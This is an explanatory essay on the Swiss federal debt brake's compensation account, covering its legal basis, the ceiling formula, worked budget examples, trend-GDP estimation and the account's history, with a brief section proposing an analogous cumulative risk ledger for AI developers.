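# The Swiss debt brake's compensation account as a model for a cumulative AI risk ledger

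## What is the Swiss debt brake, and what is the compensation account for?

The Swiss debt brake is a constitutional rule that requires the federal government to keep spending and receipts in balance over the longer term. It sets a ceiling on federal spending each year. The ceiling is above the year's receipts in a slump, which allows a deficit, and below them in a boom, which requires a surplus. Voters adopted the rule in December 2001, and it first applied to the 2003 budget. Most of the 26 cantons, Switzerland's member states, also have debt brakes, and Germany later based its own largely on the Swiss one.

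The debt brake's compensation account is a running total of how far federal spending has been above or below the ceiling. When the account is in deficit, the government and Parliament have to eliminate the deficit by lowering the ceiling in later years.

### Why the earlier rules failed

Swiss concern about federal debt predates the debt brake. At the end of the Second World War, the Confederation owed 9 billion francs, about half of gross domestic product (GDP). A decade later, the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, still considered the debt untenable. It proposed a new constitutional article, 42bis, which voters accepted on 11 May 1958. The article required the Confederation to pay off the accumulated shortfall on its balance sheet, taking the state of the economy into account, but didn't specify an amount, a deadline or any consequence for failure.

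The duty seemed to work for a while. The Confederation ran surpluses in almost every year of the 1960s, though the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Schuldenbremse* (2000), the dispatch that presented the debt brake to Parliament, credits exceptional economic growth rather than the article. Debt rose again in the second half of the 1970s. In the 1980s it fell as a share of GDP, but only because the economy grew faster than the debt. Then, in the nine years to the end of 1999, gross federal debt almost tripled to more than 100 billion francs, or about a quarter of GDP. By then, the shortfall that the Constitution required the Confederation to pay off exceeded 70 billion francs.

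Part of the rise came from economic stagnation between 1991 and 1996, and part from the cost of topping up public pension funds and refinancing the federal railways. But federal spending also grew by 4.2 per cent a year from 1990 to 1999, roughly twice as fast as GDP, and a good share of the deficits was structural, meaning it would have persisted in a normal economy. *The Swiss debt brake* (2013), the Swiss Federal Council's review of the rule's first decade, points to two asymmetries in Swiss politics that make such deficits likely. Raising the main federal taxes takes a constitutional amendment, which the people and the cantons must approve, whereas Parliament can typically raise spending by a simple majority. Politicians also find it easier to allow a deficit in a recession than to run a matching surplus in the upturn.

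Article 42bis solved neither problem. The Federal Finance Administration, which manages the Confederation's budget, wrote in its brochure *The debt brake* (2023) that the duty to reduce debt had "remained a dead letter" because, although everyone agreed on the principle, there was a reason to depart from it in each particular case.

Parliament and voters tried firmer rules in the 1990s. From 1995, larger new subsidies and spending commitments needed a majority of all members in each chamber. In June 1998 voters accepted a temporary limit on the deficit itself. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über Massnahmen zum Haushaltausgleich* (1997) allowed a deficit of at most 5 billion francs in 1999, 2.5 billion in 2000 and 2 per cent of receipts in 2001. If a target was missed, the government and Parliament had to make savings, but nobody had to compensate for a deficit that stayed within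 the limit. Under a permanent version of the rule, a government could therefore have borrowed 2 per cent of receipts every year, whatever the state of the economy. That was about 950 million francs on the receipts then planned for 2001. The Swiss Federal Council objected to a permanent limit of this kind on this ground in 2000, and also found it too restrictive.

In 1994 a small parliamentary group had already called for a limit on the growth of federal spending, with any excess deducted from the permitted total over the following four years. The government shared the aim but rejected the design, partly because it could deepen a recession and partly because slower spending growth does not by itself close a deficit. It consulted the cantons and parties on two debt brake proposals of its own in 1995 and 1996, then postponed the project until the budget was near balance.

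The Swiss Federal Council concluded from past experience that provisions without sanctions have little or no effect. It also cited foreign examples, including the American Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, whose limits Congress had not always kept. Its officials then simulated the years 1988 to 1999 under the proposed rule, using only the forecasts available at the time. Strict application would have required some 32 billion francs of cuts and turned an actual cumulative deficit of nearly 30 billion into a surplus of just over 1 billion. The surplus looks better than it should because it includes about 3 billion from the 1998 sale of shares in the telephone company Swisscom, the kind of one-off income that the brake's formula leaves out. The government also conceded that nobody could simply have made such cuts in each year's budget round. Even with those reservations, the gap between the actual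 and simulated balances is large. Gross debt would still have risen in the simulation, because items such as the refinancing of the railways added to it without passing through the yearly financing statement.

Both chambers of Parliament passed the amendment on 22 June 2001, the National Council by 127 votes to 64 and the Council of States by 34 to 6. The centre-right parties and the business associations campaigned for it. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the trade union federation and two smaller parties opposed it. According to Dubach's *Souverän will dauerhaftes Gleichgewicht der Bundesfinanzen* (2010), they argued that the rule would replace political decisions with a mathematical formula and block new spending while leaving tax cuts possible. The government replied in the official voters' booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 2001* (Swiss Federal Council, 2001), that the rule fixed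 only total spending, leaving Parliament free to divide it, and that a tax cut would lower receipts and so force an equal cut in spending. This reply answers the charge about deficits but does not fully answer the opponents' deeper complaint that the level of receipts would now determine how much the state could do.

On 2 December 2001, voters accepted the debt brake with 84.7 per cent in favour, by 1,472,259 votes to 265,090, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 2001* (2002). Turnout was 37.8 per cent. A majority in every canton voted yes, from about 75 per cent in Ticino, Geneva and Jura to about 90 per cent in Nidwalden, Appenzell Innerrhoden and St. Gallen. Dubach reports that two thirds of Social Democrat sympathisers voted in favour, against their party's advice.

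### What Article 126 requires

The rule takes up five short paragraphs of Article 126 of the Constitution. Paragraph 1 states the principle that the Confederation keeps its income and expenditure in balance over the longer term. This principle was already in force before the vote, but it had not kept the budget balanced on its own. Voters added the rules for applying it in paragraphs 2 to 5. These replaced the old paragraph 2, which had required the Confederation to pay off its accumulated shortfall. The new aim, to stop debt from rising in francs, was more modest and easier to check. Economic growth would then shrink the debt as a share of GDP.

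Paragraph 2 sets a ceiling on total spending in the budget Parliament approves, based on expected receipts and the economic situation. Paragraph 3 lets Parliament raise this ceiling for exceptional needs. Paragraph 4 adds a duty that Article 42bis lacked. If the state's accounts show that spending exceeded the ceiling, the Confederation must compensate for the excess in subsequent years. *The Swiss Debt Brake* (Beljean and Geier, 2013) calls this duty the "crucial feature". Paragraph 5 leaves the details to ordinary law, in practice the Financial Budget Act. *Switzerland* (Gesley, 2016), a report for the US Law Library of Congress, gives an English translation of the Act.

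The Act turns paragraph 2 into a formula:

expenditure ceiling = estimated receipts × cyclical factor

cyclical factor = trend real GDP ÷ expected real GDP

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in neither a boom nor a slump. When the economy is on trend, the factor is 1 and the Confederation may spend what it takes in. If output falls 2 per cent short of trend, the factor rises to about 1.02, and spending may exceed receipts by about 2 per cent. If output is above trend, the factor drops below 1, and the Confederation must leave part of the year's receipts unspent. For 2027, the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) gives a factor of 1.007, which permits a deficit of 653 million francs. The planned deficit under the ceiling is 469 million, so the budget complies with 184 million to spare.

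A stricter rule that required spending to equal receipts every year would be simpler, but it would force the government to cut spending in a recession, when tax receipts fall, and encourage it to spend freely in a boom. The factor removes most of that swing from the spending ceiling. The debt brake controls the structural balance, which is the budget balance without the effect of the economic cycle.

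These rules apply to the ordinary budget, which contains the Confederation's regular spending and receipts. Parliament can allow extraordinary spending above the ordinary ceiling because of events outside the Confederation's control, such as a natural disaster or a severe recession, or because of accounting changes and one-time peaks in payments. This spending must amount to at least 0.5 per cent of the ceiling and be approved by a majority of all members in each chamber, not just those present. One-off receipts, such as the proceeds of selling a state shareholding, are also excluded from the formula so that they cannot pay for permanent commitments. Since 2010, a separate amortisation account has tracked extraordinary spending and receipts.

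The division between the ordinary and extraordinary budgets is partly political. The Swiss Federal Council acknowledged in 2013 that the test of whether an event lies outside federal control leaves some room for interpretation. Spending can also move from one budget to the other. The 2026 budget still treats 470 million francs of spending on people who fled to Switzerland from Ukraine as extraordinary, but from 2027 all such spending falls under the ordinary ceiling.

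### A yearly limit and a running tally

The formula sets next year's ceiling from next year's receipts and economic conditions, so the ceiling is the same whether the Confederation kept to this year's limit or overshot it by a billion francs. Suppose the ceiling is 100 in each of five years and the government spends 102 each time. Under a yearly limit, these are five small breaches, none of which looks alarming and each of which has an excuse specific to that year. In the sixth year the ceiling is 100 again, and debt is permanently higher by 10.

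A running tally carries the overspending of the first five years into the sixth. It adds up the differences between permitted and actual spending, so after five years it stands at −10, and paragraph 4 requires later ceilings to come down until that 10 is gone. An overrun therefore only postpones the need to save, because the same government or its successor has to find the money later. Together, the tally and the duty to correct it limit the sum of the yearly differences, rather than each difference separately as a yearly limit does.

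The compensation account records both overspending against the approved budget and errors in forecasting receipts. The Swiss Federal Council expected overspending to stay within a few hundred million francs a year, whereas forecasting errors could reach several billion. These errors matter because Parliament sets the spending ceiling before the year begins, on the basis of forecasts. In 1993, federal receipts came in 3.9 billion francs below budget, equal to about a tenth of that year's spending. That shortfall would not have broken a rule that covered only the budget vote, but the debt would still have grown. Officials calculate the account entry after the year has closed, using actual receipts instead of estimates.

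Because the account keeps a record of the amount, Parliament does not have to correct a deficit in the very next budget, which might fall in a recession. The 1958 duty also allowed delay, but it included no yearly figure to measure the delay against.

Despite its name, the compensation account holds no money. The Swiss Federal Council calls it "a set of statistics" rather than an account in the bookkeeping sense, and from the start the government planned to keep it outside the state's financial statements. Alliance Sud, a Swiss development policy organisation that criticises the debt brake, likens it to a *Milchbüchlein*, a notebook for simple household sums, rather than a wallet. When the Confederation spends less than the ceiling allows, the unspent money reduces its borrowing or its debt, and the account only records the amount. A credit of 1 billion francs means that debt is 1 billion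 lower than if spending had exactly matched the ceiling.

People who want to limit catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), such as the chance that an AI system helps to cause deaths on a vast scale, face a similar problem because risk adds up over months and across models. A chance of one in a thousand each month comes to more than one in a hundred over a year, and every further developer adds to it. Much of the discussion concerns thresholds, but the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, starts from the observation that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that automated evaluators with access to developers' code and research notes forecast the probability of specific disasters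 over the next one, three, six and twelve months, and that regulators use the forecasts as a trigger. Such forecasts might supply the figures for a risk ceiling, a limit on the danger that a developer may create in a given period. But a limit on each period doesn't settle what happens after a breach. A developer that exceeds it in March and respects it in April begins May with a clean record, although the people exposed in March ran the extra risk. A risk ledger on the Swiss pattern would carry the March overrun forward and require the developer to make up for it. This assumes that later caution can make up for earlier danger, which is much less clear than that later savings can make up for overspending.

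## How is each year's entry worked out, and what must follow a deficit?

Officials calculate the expenditure ceiling twice, once from forecasts for the budget and again from actual receipts after the year ends. The later figure determines whether the year brings a credit or a debit. Articles 13 to 18 of the Financial Budget Act (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt*, 2005) set out both calculations and the duty that follows a deficit.

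### Two calculations of the same ceiling

Work on a budget starts in February of the previous year. The Federal Council updates its financial plan, compares planned spending with the estimated ceiling and, if the plans exceed it, tells the departments to find savings. The ceiling then limits the budget that Parliament approves. Under Article 14, the Federal Council and Parliament must also take the ceiling into account when handling any bill with financial effects.

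The 2025 budget, for example, assumed ordinary receipts of 85,333 million francs and a cyclical factor of 1.006, according to the Federal Council's report on that year's accounts, *Botschaft zur Staatsrechnung 2025* (2026). Multiplying the two gave a spending ceiling of 85,845 million. Parliament approved 85,816 million, 29 million below the ceiling.

At the end of the year, officials put the new figures into the same formula. Article 16 of the Act mentions only the correction for actual receipts, but in practice officials also update the cyclical factor. In 2013, the Swiss Federal Council described the procedure as a recalculation based on actual receipts and revised economic forecasts.

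| CHF million | Budget for 2025 | Accounts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 85,333 | 87,219 |
| Cyclical factor | 1.006 | 1.003 |
| Expenditure ceiling | 85,845 | 87,481 |
| Ordinary spending | 85,816 | 86,034 |
| Ceiling minus spending | 29 | 1,446 |

The last line of the right-hand column is the entry, apart from a small rounding difference. Under a temporary rule from 2023, a surplus like this one goes to the amortisation account, while a deficit still goes to the compensation account.

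In 2025 the Confederation's ordinary spending exceeded the budget, by 218 million francs, for the first time since the debt brake began. Spending was still 1.4 billion below the ceiling, because higher receipts had raised the ceiling after the fact. Conversely, a government that spends exactly what Parliament approved will cause a debit if receipts fall far enough short of the forecast. The entry therefore measures the effect on debt, after allowing for the economic cycle, and is a poor guide to how closely departments kept to their budgets.

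Since 2022, the annual accounts have had to include a statement of compliance with the debt brake, which gives the receipts, the cyclical factor and the spending. Anyone can multiply the receipts by the factor, but checking the factor is harder because it depends on an estimate of trend GDP.

### Where the deviations come from

The Swiss Federal Council attributes the entries to forecasting errors, budget underruns and planned surpluses. The 2025 result breaks down in this way:

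| Source of the 2025 entry | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Receipts above forecast | +1,897 |
| Lower cyclical factor | −262 |
| Spending above budget | −218 |
| Planned surplus | +29 |
| Total | +1,446 |

Forecasting errors account for the top two lines. About 1.5 billion francs of the extra receipts came from profit tax in the canton of Geneva. Companies there had made unusually high profits in 2022 and 2023, and the canton had failed to send some provisional tax bills for 2019 to 2024. Much of the 2025 entry therefore reflects earlier years and a billing error.

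The economy grew by 1.4 per cent in 2025, below the forecast of 1.7 per cent, which alone would have raised the factor and allowed a larger deficit. The factor fell instead because statisticians had revised the national accounts in the summer of 2025, which raised GDP for earlier years and changed the estimate of what the economy could produce. The Bundesrat warns that comparing the output shortfall assumed in the budget, 0.6 per cent, with the later estimate of 0.3 per cent is not meaningful. The new factor still lowered the ceiling by 262 million francs.

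Forecasters often underestimate the size of economic swings, so receipts tend to exceed the estimate in good years and fall short of it when the economy turns down. Large debits are therefore most likely at the start of a slump.

Under the government's proposal of 2000, overspending would have produced a debit, but money that Parliament approved and departments left unspent would have lapsed without being credited. The government hoped to set this unspent money against extraordinary spending. Parliament changed the calculation as part of a savings programme in 2003, and since then the whole difference between the recalculated ceiling and actual spending has counted. The new method was simpler. It also reduces the debit that follows a slump in receipts, because it counts the automatic fall in some federal spending, notably the cantons' shares of federal taxes.

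Planned surpluses are usually small. The government tends to present a budget tens or hundreds of millions of francs below the ceiling, so that Parliament can add to some items without cutting others. Whatever Parliament leaves unused improves the year's entry if it is still there at the end of the year.

### A worked example from the 2027 budget

In the government's budget proposal for 2027, published on 21 August 2026, planned spending is 184 million francs below the ceiling (Federal Finance Administration, *2027 budget with integrated task and financial plan for 2028 to 2030*, 2026).

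The permitted deficit of 653 million and the factor of 1.007 imply receipts of about 93.3 billion. The published factor has only three decimal places, so actual receipts could be several billion higher or lower, but this hardly affects the example. On these numbers, the ceiling is 93,953 million and planned spending is 93,769 million.

Suppose receipts are 1,500 million lower than forecast. This shortfall and everything in the two right-hand columns below are invented.

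| CHF million | Budget for 2027 | Receipts fall short, economy as forecast | Receipts fall short, GDP 1% below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 93,300 | 91,800 | 91,800 |
| Cyclical factor | 1.007 | 1.007 | 1.015 |
| Expenditure ceiling | 93,953 | 92,443 | 93,177 |
| Ordinary spending | 93,769 | 93,769 | 93,769 |
| Ceiling minus spending | +184 | −1,326 | −592 |

If the economy performs as forecast but taxes bring in less, the ceiling drops by 1,511 million. The planned surplus absorbs 184 million of this, and the account is debited 1,326 million. Unspent money would reduce the debit franc for franc, so if departments used 500 million less than Parliament approved, the debit would be 826 million.

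A weaker economy makes the debit smaller, because part of the lost revenue is cyclical and a higher cyclical factor permits a larger deficit. The Swiss government expected this effect when the United States imposed additional tariffs on Swiss goods in 2025. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *2026 budget with integrated task and financial plan for 2027 to 2029*, a slowdown would probably reduce value added tax receipts in 2026, but the cyclical factor would offset this and leave spending unaffected. Further effects on receipts would come later.

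That delay is a weakness of the method. The factor depends on GDP in the current year, but some profit tax arrives years after companies earn the profits, as in Geneva. A recession can therefore reduce receipts after the economy has returned to normal, when the factor no longer adjusts for the loss. The formula also assumes that receipts rise and fall in proportion to GDP. Beljean and Geier regard this as consistent with the empirical tests, but it need not hold every year. In the invented case, receipts are 1.6 per cent below forecast and GDP is only 1 per cent below, so even a fully responsive factor could not have prevented a debit.

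For the moment, neither debit would force any savings, because the compensation account has a credit balance of about 20 billion francs.

### How the estimate of trend GDP changes the entry

Nobody can observe trend GDP, so economists have to estimate it from the GDP series. For the 2003 budget, Swiss officials used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method of smoothing. It finds the trend values τ that make the following sum as small as possible, where y is actual real GDP, usually in logarithms:

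Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The left-hand sum grows when the trend departs from actual GDP, and the right-hand sum grows when the trend's growth rate changes from year to year. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals actual GDP, the cyclical factor is always 1 and the government can never run a cyclical deficit. If λ is extremely large, the trend becomes a straight line. The Swiss chose a λ of 100 because in simulations it gave the best response to the economic cycle. They applied the filter to 24 years of annual data.

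The method is least reliable at the end of the series, the part that matters for a budget. When GDP drops in the latest year, no later figures show whether the drop is temporary, and the estimated trend bends down towards the new value. In the 2003 budget, only about 40 per cent of a revision to the growth forecast fed through to the cyclical factor. From the 2004 budget, officials used a modified filter that gave less weight to the actual GDP figures, and they left out forecasts for years beyond the budget year. About 80 per cent of a revision then fed through.

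The right-hand column of the 2027 example assumes the 80 per cent response. With the original filter's 40 per cent, the factor would be about 1.011 instead of 1.015, and the ceiling would be 92,810 million. The debit would rise from 592 to 959 million, even though the Confederation would have collected and spent the same amounts.

Yet Article 13 refers only to a smoothed long-term trend, and the Swiss Federal Council confirms that neither the Act nor its ordinance prescribes a method for calculating it. Officials can therefore change the size of future entries without a vote in Parliament.

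The pandemic made the modified filter less reliable. When the Federal Finance Administration estimated the trend for the 2021 budget, it replaced the GDP figures for 2020 and 2021 with a straight line from 2019 to 2022, but kept the actual forecast in the other half of the formula. The slump also lowered the estimated trend so much that the factor for 2022 was already below 1, which would have required a surplus while the economy was probably still recovering.

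The Administration's economists compared many alternatives and asked outside experts to review the results. Sturm, Sarferaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gutachten zu alternativen Berechnungsmethoden des Trend-BIP für den Konjunkturfaktor*, preferred a version of the filter that corrects for short-time work, in which employees temporarily work fewer hours. The correction treats a sudden slump as a loss of working hours instead of a fall in productivity. In normal times the result is the same as before, but after the pandemic the factor would have stayed above 1 until 2023. The disadvantage is that measured booms and slumps no longer cancel out over time. Klaus Neusser, who also reviewed the comparison, saw less reason for change. He argued that the government should not adopt a new procedure to accommodate a subjective impression that the existing one had shortcomings during the pandemic.

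The Swiss Trade Union Federation's *Fehlkonstruktion der Schuldenbremse* argues more generally that the modified filter presupposes fairly short booms and recessions. In a long recession, it says, the filter wrongly indicates that the economy is back to normal, and the government has to make savings. This criticism is hard to dismiss, since any filter of this type will eventually treat several years of low output as the trend. The federation pointed to the Swiss National Bank's use of a production function, which estimates what an economy could produce from the resources available to it.

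The government has since moved in this direction. In the 2025 accounts, trend GDP comes from a production function of the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. Such methods can use indicators like short-time work directly, but Sturm and colleagues point out that they need more data, involve more assumptions and are hard for outsiders to follow. They also leave more room for discretion.

A mistaken trend would be hard to detect from the compensation account, because officials use the same kind of estimate before and after the year. If the factor were too high by 0.005 on average and receipts were 90 billion francs, the government could borrow an extra 450 million every year without any debit to the account. The Administration's economists therefore tested whether each method produced a factor that averaged about 1, and found that the European Commission's production function tended to give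 a higher figure for Switzerland.

### What a deficit in the account requires

Article 17 of the Financial Budget Act requires the government and Parliament to remove a deficit "over several years" by lowering the expenditure ceilings. If the deficit exceeds 6 per cent of total federal spending in the past financial year, they must remove the excess within the next three financial years.

The 6 per cent test applies to the account's balance. Gesley's summary describes it as a test of whether spending exceeds the ceiling by more than 6 per cent, but the translation of the Act in the same report correctly refers to the account's shortfall. Five consecutive overruns of 1.5 per cent would therefore take an account that started at zero past the threshold, even though each year's overrun was well below 6 per cent.

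With total spending of 87.6 billion francs in 2025, the threshold is about 5.3 billion. One very bad year could exceed it. In 1993, receipts fell short by about a tenth of spending, which would have exceeded the threshold unless a higher cyclical factor and budget underruns had absorbed much of the shortfall.

In an invented case, the Confederation spent 90 billion francs last year and the account shows a deficit of 7.5 billion. The threshold is 5.4 billion, so the Confederation must eliminate the excess of 2.1 billion within three years. Equal steps would lower each year's ceiling by 700 million. If receipts stay at 90 billion and the economy is on trend, the ceiling drops from 90 billion to 89.3 billion.

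| End of year | Ceiling before correction (CHF billion) | Reduced ceiling and spending (CHF billion) | Entry (CHF billion) | Account balance (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | −7.5 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 89.3 | +0.7 | −6.8 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 89.3 | +0.7 | −6.1 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 89.3 | +0.7 | −5.4 |

The account can recover only if officials compare spending with the ceiling as it stood before the correction. If they used the reduced ceiling, spending would match it exactly, the entry would be zero and the deficit would never shrink. The temporary rule that sends surpluses to the amortisation account doesn't interfere with this, because it applies only while the compensation account has no deficit.

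After three years the account still has a deficit of 5.4 billion, and the Act sets no deadline for removing it. The government would need another nine years at 600 million a year, or eighteen at 300 million. Unexpectedly high receipts would shorten the process, and a new shortfall would lengthen it.

The three-year deadline also gives less time than it appears to. The government presented the 2025 accounts on 20 March 2026, when the 2026 budget was already in force. If the three years run from the end of the year in which the deficit arose, only two complete budget rounds remain. Any savings in the first year would have to come from money Parliament has already approved.

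The required correction equals the deficit, with no surcharge for exceeding the ceiling and no interest for late repayment. Delay still costs money, since the Confederation pays interest on the additional debt and those payments use up room under later ceilings. When interest rates are low, however, this gives a government little reason to hurry.

### Who has to act, and who can compel them

Responsibility falls first on the Federal Council. Article 18 requires it to make the savings within its own powers and to propose any legal changes needed for further savings, while respecting the cantons' rights to take part in the process. It may also block spending that Parliament has already approved, but it can't withhold payments that people are legally entitled to or that the Confederation has bindingly promised in an individual case.

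Parliament faces stricter requirements once the deficit exceeds 6 per cent. It must then decide on the government's proposed legal changes in the same session, declare them urgent and bring them into force immediately. It must also save the total the government proposes, though it can apparently choose different cuts to reach it. Below the threshold, the Act sets no such timetable and does not bind Parliament to the government's total.

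"Several years" therefore leaves a great deal of discretion. Gesley notes that the Act specifies no exact timeline for an ordinary deficit. It also sets no minimum yearly reduction. The Swiss Federal Council maintains that the rules allow some flexibility but prevent governments from putting off adjustments indefinitely. This is convincing for the part of a deficit above 6 per cent, but below that level a government could make token reductions for a decade and claim to be complying.

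The Swiss government describes the correction as a sanction, but the only consequence of a deficit is a lower spending ceiling, and the beneficiaries of federal spending lose out. Short-term savings rarely affect spending fixed by law, such as social insurance, so defence, education and research, and agriculture are more exposed to cuts.

As part of its general duty to examine the federal budget, the Swiss Federal Audit Office checks whether the accounts comply with the debt brake and reports its findings in its annual report. The debt brake articles (13 to 18) give the office no power to impose a cut, and they don't mention the courts. Under Article 189 of the Constitution, nobody can challenge acts of the Federal Assembly or the Federal Council before the Federal Supreme Court unless a statute provides an exception, and the debt brake articles contain none. A citizen who thinks the government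 is correcting a deficit too slowly therefore has no evident way to sue. Parliament can also change the deadlines, since they are in an ordinary law.

### Correction during a recession

The most serious economic objection to the correction duty is to its timing. Receipts fall short of forecasts when the economy turns down, so a large deficit is likely to appear in the account at the start of a recession. The three-year period for correcting the part above 6 per cent would then begin when spending cuts do particular harm. The Swiss Federal Council acknowledged in 2013 that the duty could in theory conflict with the economic situation.

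The cyclical factor reduces the conflict. If receipts are 90 billion francs and the factor is 1.02, the ceiling is 91.8 billion. A correction of 700 million lowers it to 91.1 billion, which allows a deficit of 1.1 billion. The budget still supports the economy, but by less than it would without the correction. The government can also postpone correcting the part of the account's deficit below 6 per cent until conditions improve.

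Neither of these helps with a persistent structural deficit. Article 17 spreads out the correction of past overruns, but the formula for the next ceiling starts from the latest estimate of receipts. If receipts have fallen permanently, spending has to come down in the very next budget. Beljean and Geier, who otherwise judge the debt brake a success, call this aspect problematic in theory.

When the government adopted its first budget under the debt brake in September 2002, it believed that the federal finances were structurally balanced. Receipts for 2002 then came in about 4 billion francs below budget, and it became clear that much of the gap would persist. Applying the debt brake strictly would have required the government to close it in the 2004 budget. The government thought this would make the recession significantly worse and conflict with its constitutional duty to take account of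 the economic cycle.

Parliament instead added a transitional provision to the law. The provision raised the ceiling by 3 billion francs for 2004 and reduced this allowance by 1 billion a year, so the normal rule applied in full from 2007. The government also proposed saving about 3 billion compared with its earlier plans. The research firm BAK Basel Economics assessed this and a later savings programme in advance and estimated that they would reduce GDP by around 0.5 per cent. Beljean and Geier think the gradual approach was sensible, but concede that it was technically a temporary breach of the rule.

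The Act still has no general provision for this situation. Parliament may extend the repayment period for the amortisation account in special cases, but Article 17 gives it no similar power over the compensation account. To postpone the correction beyond three years, Parliament would have to change the law again.

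## What has the account recorded since 2003, and why may a credit not be spent?

The compensation account has never been in deficit. At the end of 2025 it had a credit of 20,043 million francs, equal to almost a quarter of that year's ordinary spending. The government has therefore never had to lower later ceilings to remove a deficit, and nobody knows how well that rule would work. The law gives the government no way to use a credit, so even a large balance can't raise a later ceiling.

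### The balance from 2006 to 2025

| End of year | Balance (CHF million) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6,300, then 0 | Reset to zero after the transitional period |
| 2012 | 19,400 | Credits from 2007 to 2012, minus a deduction of 1,000 in 2010 |
| 2018 | 25,563 | Further credits |
| 2019 | 27,770 | Credit of 2,206 |
| 2020 | 29,000 | Credit of 1,230 |
| 2021 | 23,500 | Deduction of 5,500 |
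| 2022 | 20,477 | Debit of 1,574 and deduction of 1,449 |
| 2023 | 20,043 | Debit of 434 |
| 2024 | 20,043 | Surplus of 1,321 went to the amortisation account |
| 2025 | 20,043 | Surplus of 1,446 went to the amortisation account |

The Swiss Federal Council gave the figures for 2006 and 2012 in its review of the debt brake's first decade, and described the rise over those years as almost uninterrupted. The figures for 2018 to 2020 are in its *Message concernant le compte d'État 2020* (2021), the French edition of its report on the 2020 accounts, and the later ones are in its report for 2025. Alliance Sud, in *Fragen und Antworten zur Schweizer Staatsverschuldung und zur Schuldenbremse* (2025), confirms that the account has never been negative.

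The credit grew fastest in the early years. From 2007 to 2012 the account gained about 20.4 billion francs before the deduction, or 3.4 billion a year. Over the next six years it gained 6.2 billion, or about 1 billion a year.

The account gained even in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when ordinary receipts fell 3.7 billion short of the budget. GDP shrank by 2.9 per cent, whereas the budget had assumed growth of 1.7 per cent, so the cyclical factor rose from 1.001 to 1.040. As a result, the recalculated ceiling was only 948 million below the budgeted one, while ordinary spending was 2.2 billion lower than planned. The 14.7 billion of pandemic spending classed as extraordinary stayed outside the calculation. The year ended with a structural surplus of 1,649 million. Of this, the 419 million planned in the budget went to the amortisation account and the rest to the compensation account.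 A recession can therefore produce a credit if the factor rises enough and departments underspend.

The account then recorded two debits, because spending exceeded the recalculated ceiling by 1,574 million in 2022 and by 434 million in 2023. The account held 23.5 billion before these debits, so the government and Parliament didn't have to do anything. If it had held nothing, the debits would have left a deficit of 2 billion and obliged them to lower later ceilings.

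A credit can therefore be used only to cancel later debits. Article 126 of the Constitution requires the Confederation to compensate for an overrun "in subsequent years". The Financial Budget Act, however, requires this only when the account is in deficit, so savings from earlier years can offset an overrun. This makes enforcement weaker than the constitutional wording suggests. If spending exceeded the ceiling every year by as much as it did in 2022, the present credit would cover the overruns for more than twelve years. Parliament still can't plan such overruns, because each new budget has to respect its ceiling whatever the account's balance. The credit covers only overruns that appear after the year has closed.

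For now the credit can shrink but not grow, because the temporary rule of 2023 sends surpluses to the amortisation account. Without that rule, the surpluses of 2024 and 2025 would have raised the credit to about 22.8 billion.

### Adjustments by decision

Overruns explain only a small part of what has left the account. Since 2006 the authorities have deliberately removed about 15 billion francs, compared with the 2 billion debited for overruns in 2022 and 2023.

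The largest removal goes back to the debt brake's difficult start. Within weeks of adopting the 2003 budget, the government had to cut its estimate of receipts by about 1 billion francs, and early in 2003 the gap proved much larger. A transitional plan then raised the ceiling by 3 billion for 2004, 2 billion for 2005 and 1 billion for 2006.

At the end of 2006 the account showed a credit of 6.3 billion francs, of which 6.0 billion came from staying below the plan's limits. Those limits had added 6 billion to the normal ceilings over three years, so the Confederation had roughly broken even against the normal ceilings. It reset the account to zero. The Swiss Federal Council explains that the plan had targeted structural deficits until 2005, so beating the plan was little evidence of compliance with the normal rule.

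The reset prevented an easily earned credit from covering later overruns. But the account's clean record is less impressive because Parliament had raised the ceilings in the years when a deficit was most likely. Under the normal ceilings, the account might well have been negative in 2004 or 2005.

The 2010 deduction had a different cause. From that year, planned surpluses in the ordinary budget went to the new amortisation account, but those from 2007 to 2009 had been credited to the compensation account. The extraordinary budget had built up a deficit of 1 billion over the same years, so the Confederation deducted 1 billion from the credit.

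In December 2020 Parliament made a similar transfer retroactively. It moved 928 million, the planned part of the 2019 surplus, to the amortisation account, which pandemic spending had pushed deep into deficit. This explains why a paper on the pandemic debt by the Swiss People's Party (UDC 2020) gives the compensation account's balance at the end of 2019 as 28.7 billion, while later accounts give 27.8 billion.

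The deduction of 5.5 billion in 2021 corrected an accounting error. Switzerland levies a withholding tax on dividends and interest and refunds much of it to taxpayers who declare the income. Some refunds come years later, so the Confederation sets aside provisions for them. Heidelberger (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics, reports that these provisions had been 5.5 billion too low. The account had therefore counted as savings some money that the Confederation expected to pay back. Parliament removed a further 1.449 billion from the account by decree in 2022.

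All five adjustments reduced the credit, so none of them helped a government hide an overrun. But they show that the balance depends on accounting decisions as well as on the formula, and one of these decisions is in dispute. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) recommended that Parliament approve the 2022 accounts but repeated a reservation it had made every year since 2017. In its view, a change in the provisions for withholding tax is neither a receipt nor an expense under the law, and so does not belong in the financing figures. The change in 2022 was 500 million francs, almost a third of that year's debit.

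When Parliament debated the 2021 accounts, Roland Fischer, a Green Liberal member of the National Council, raised the auditors' complaint. According to Heidelberger, the finance minister replied that Parliament had approved the practice for four years without opposition and that a 2023 change in the accounting system would settle the matter. The auditors have the better legal argument, since earlier approval doesn't change a definition. But the ministry's method has an economic justification, because ignoring refunds already due would make a year's surplus look larger than it is. The 5.5 billion correction shows how large that error can be.

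### Where the 19.4 billion came from

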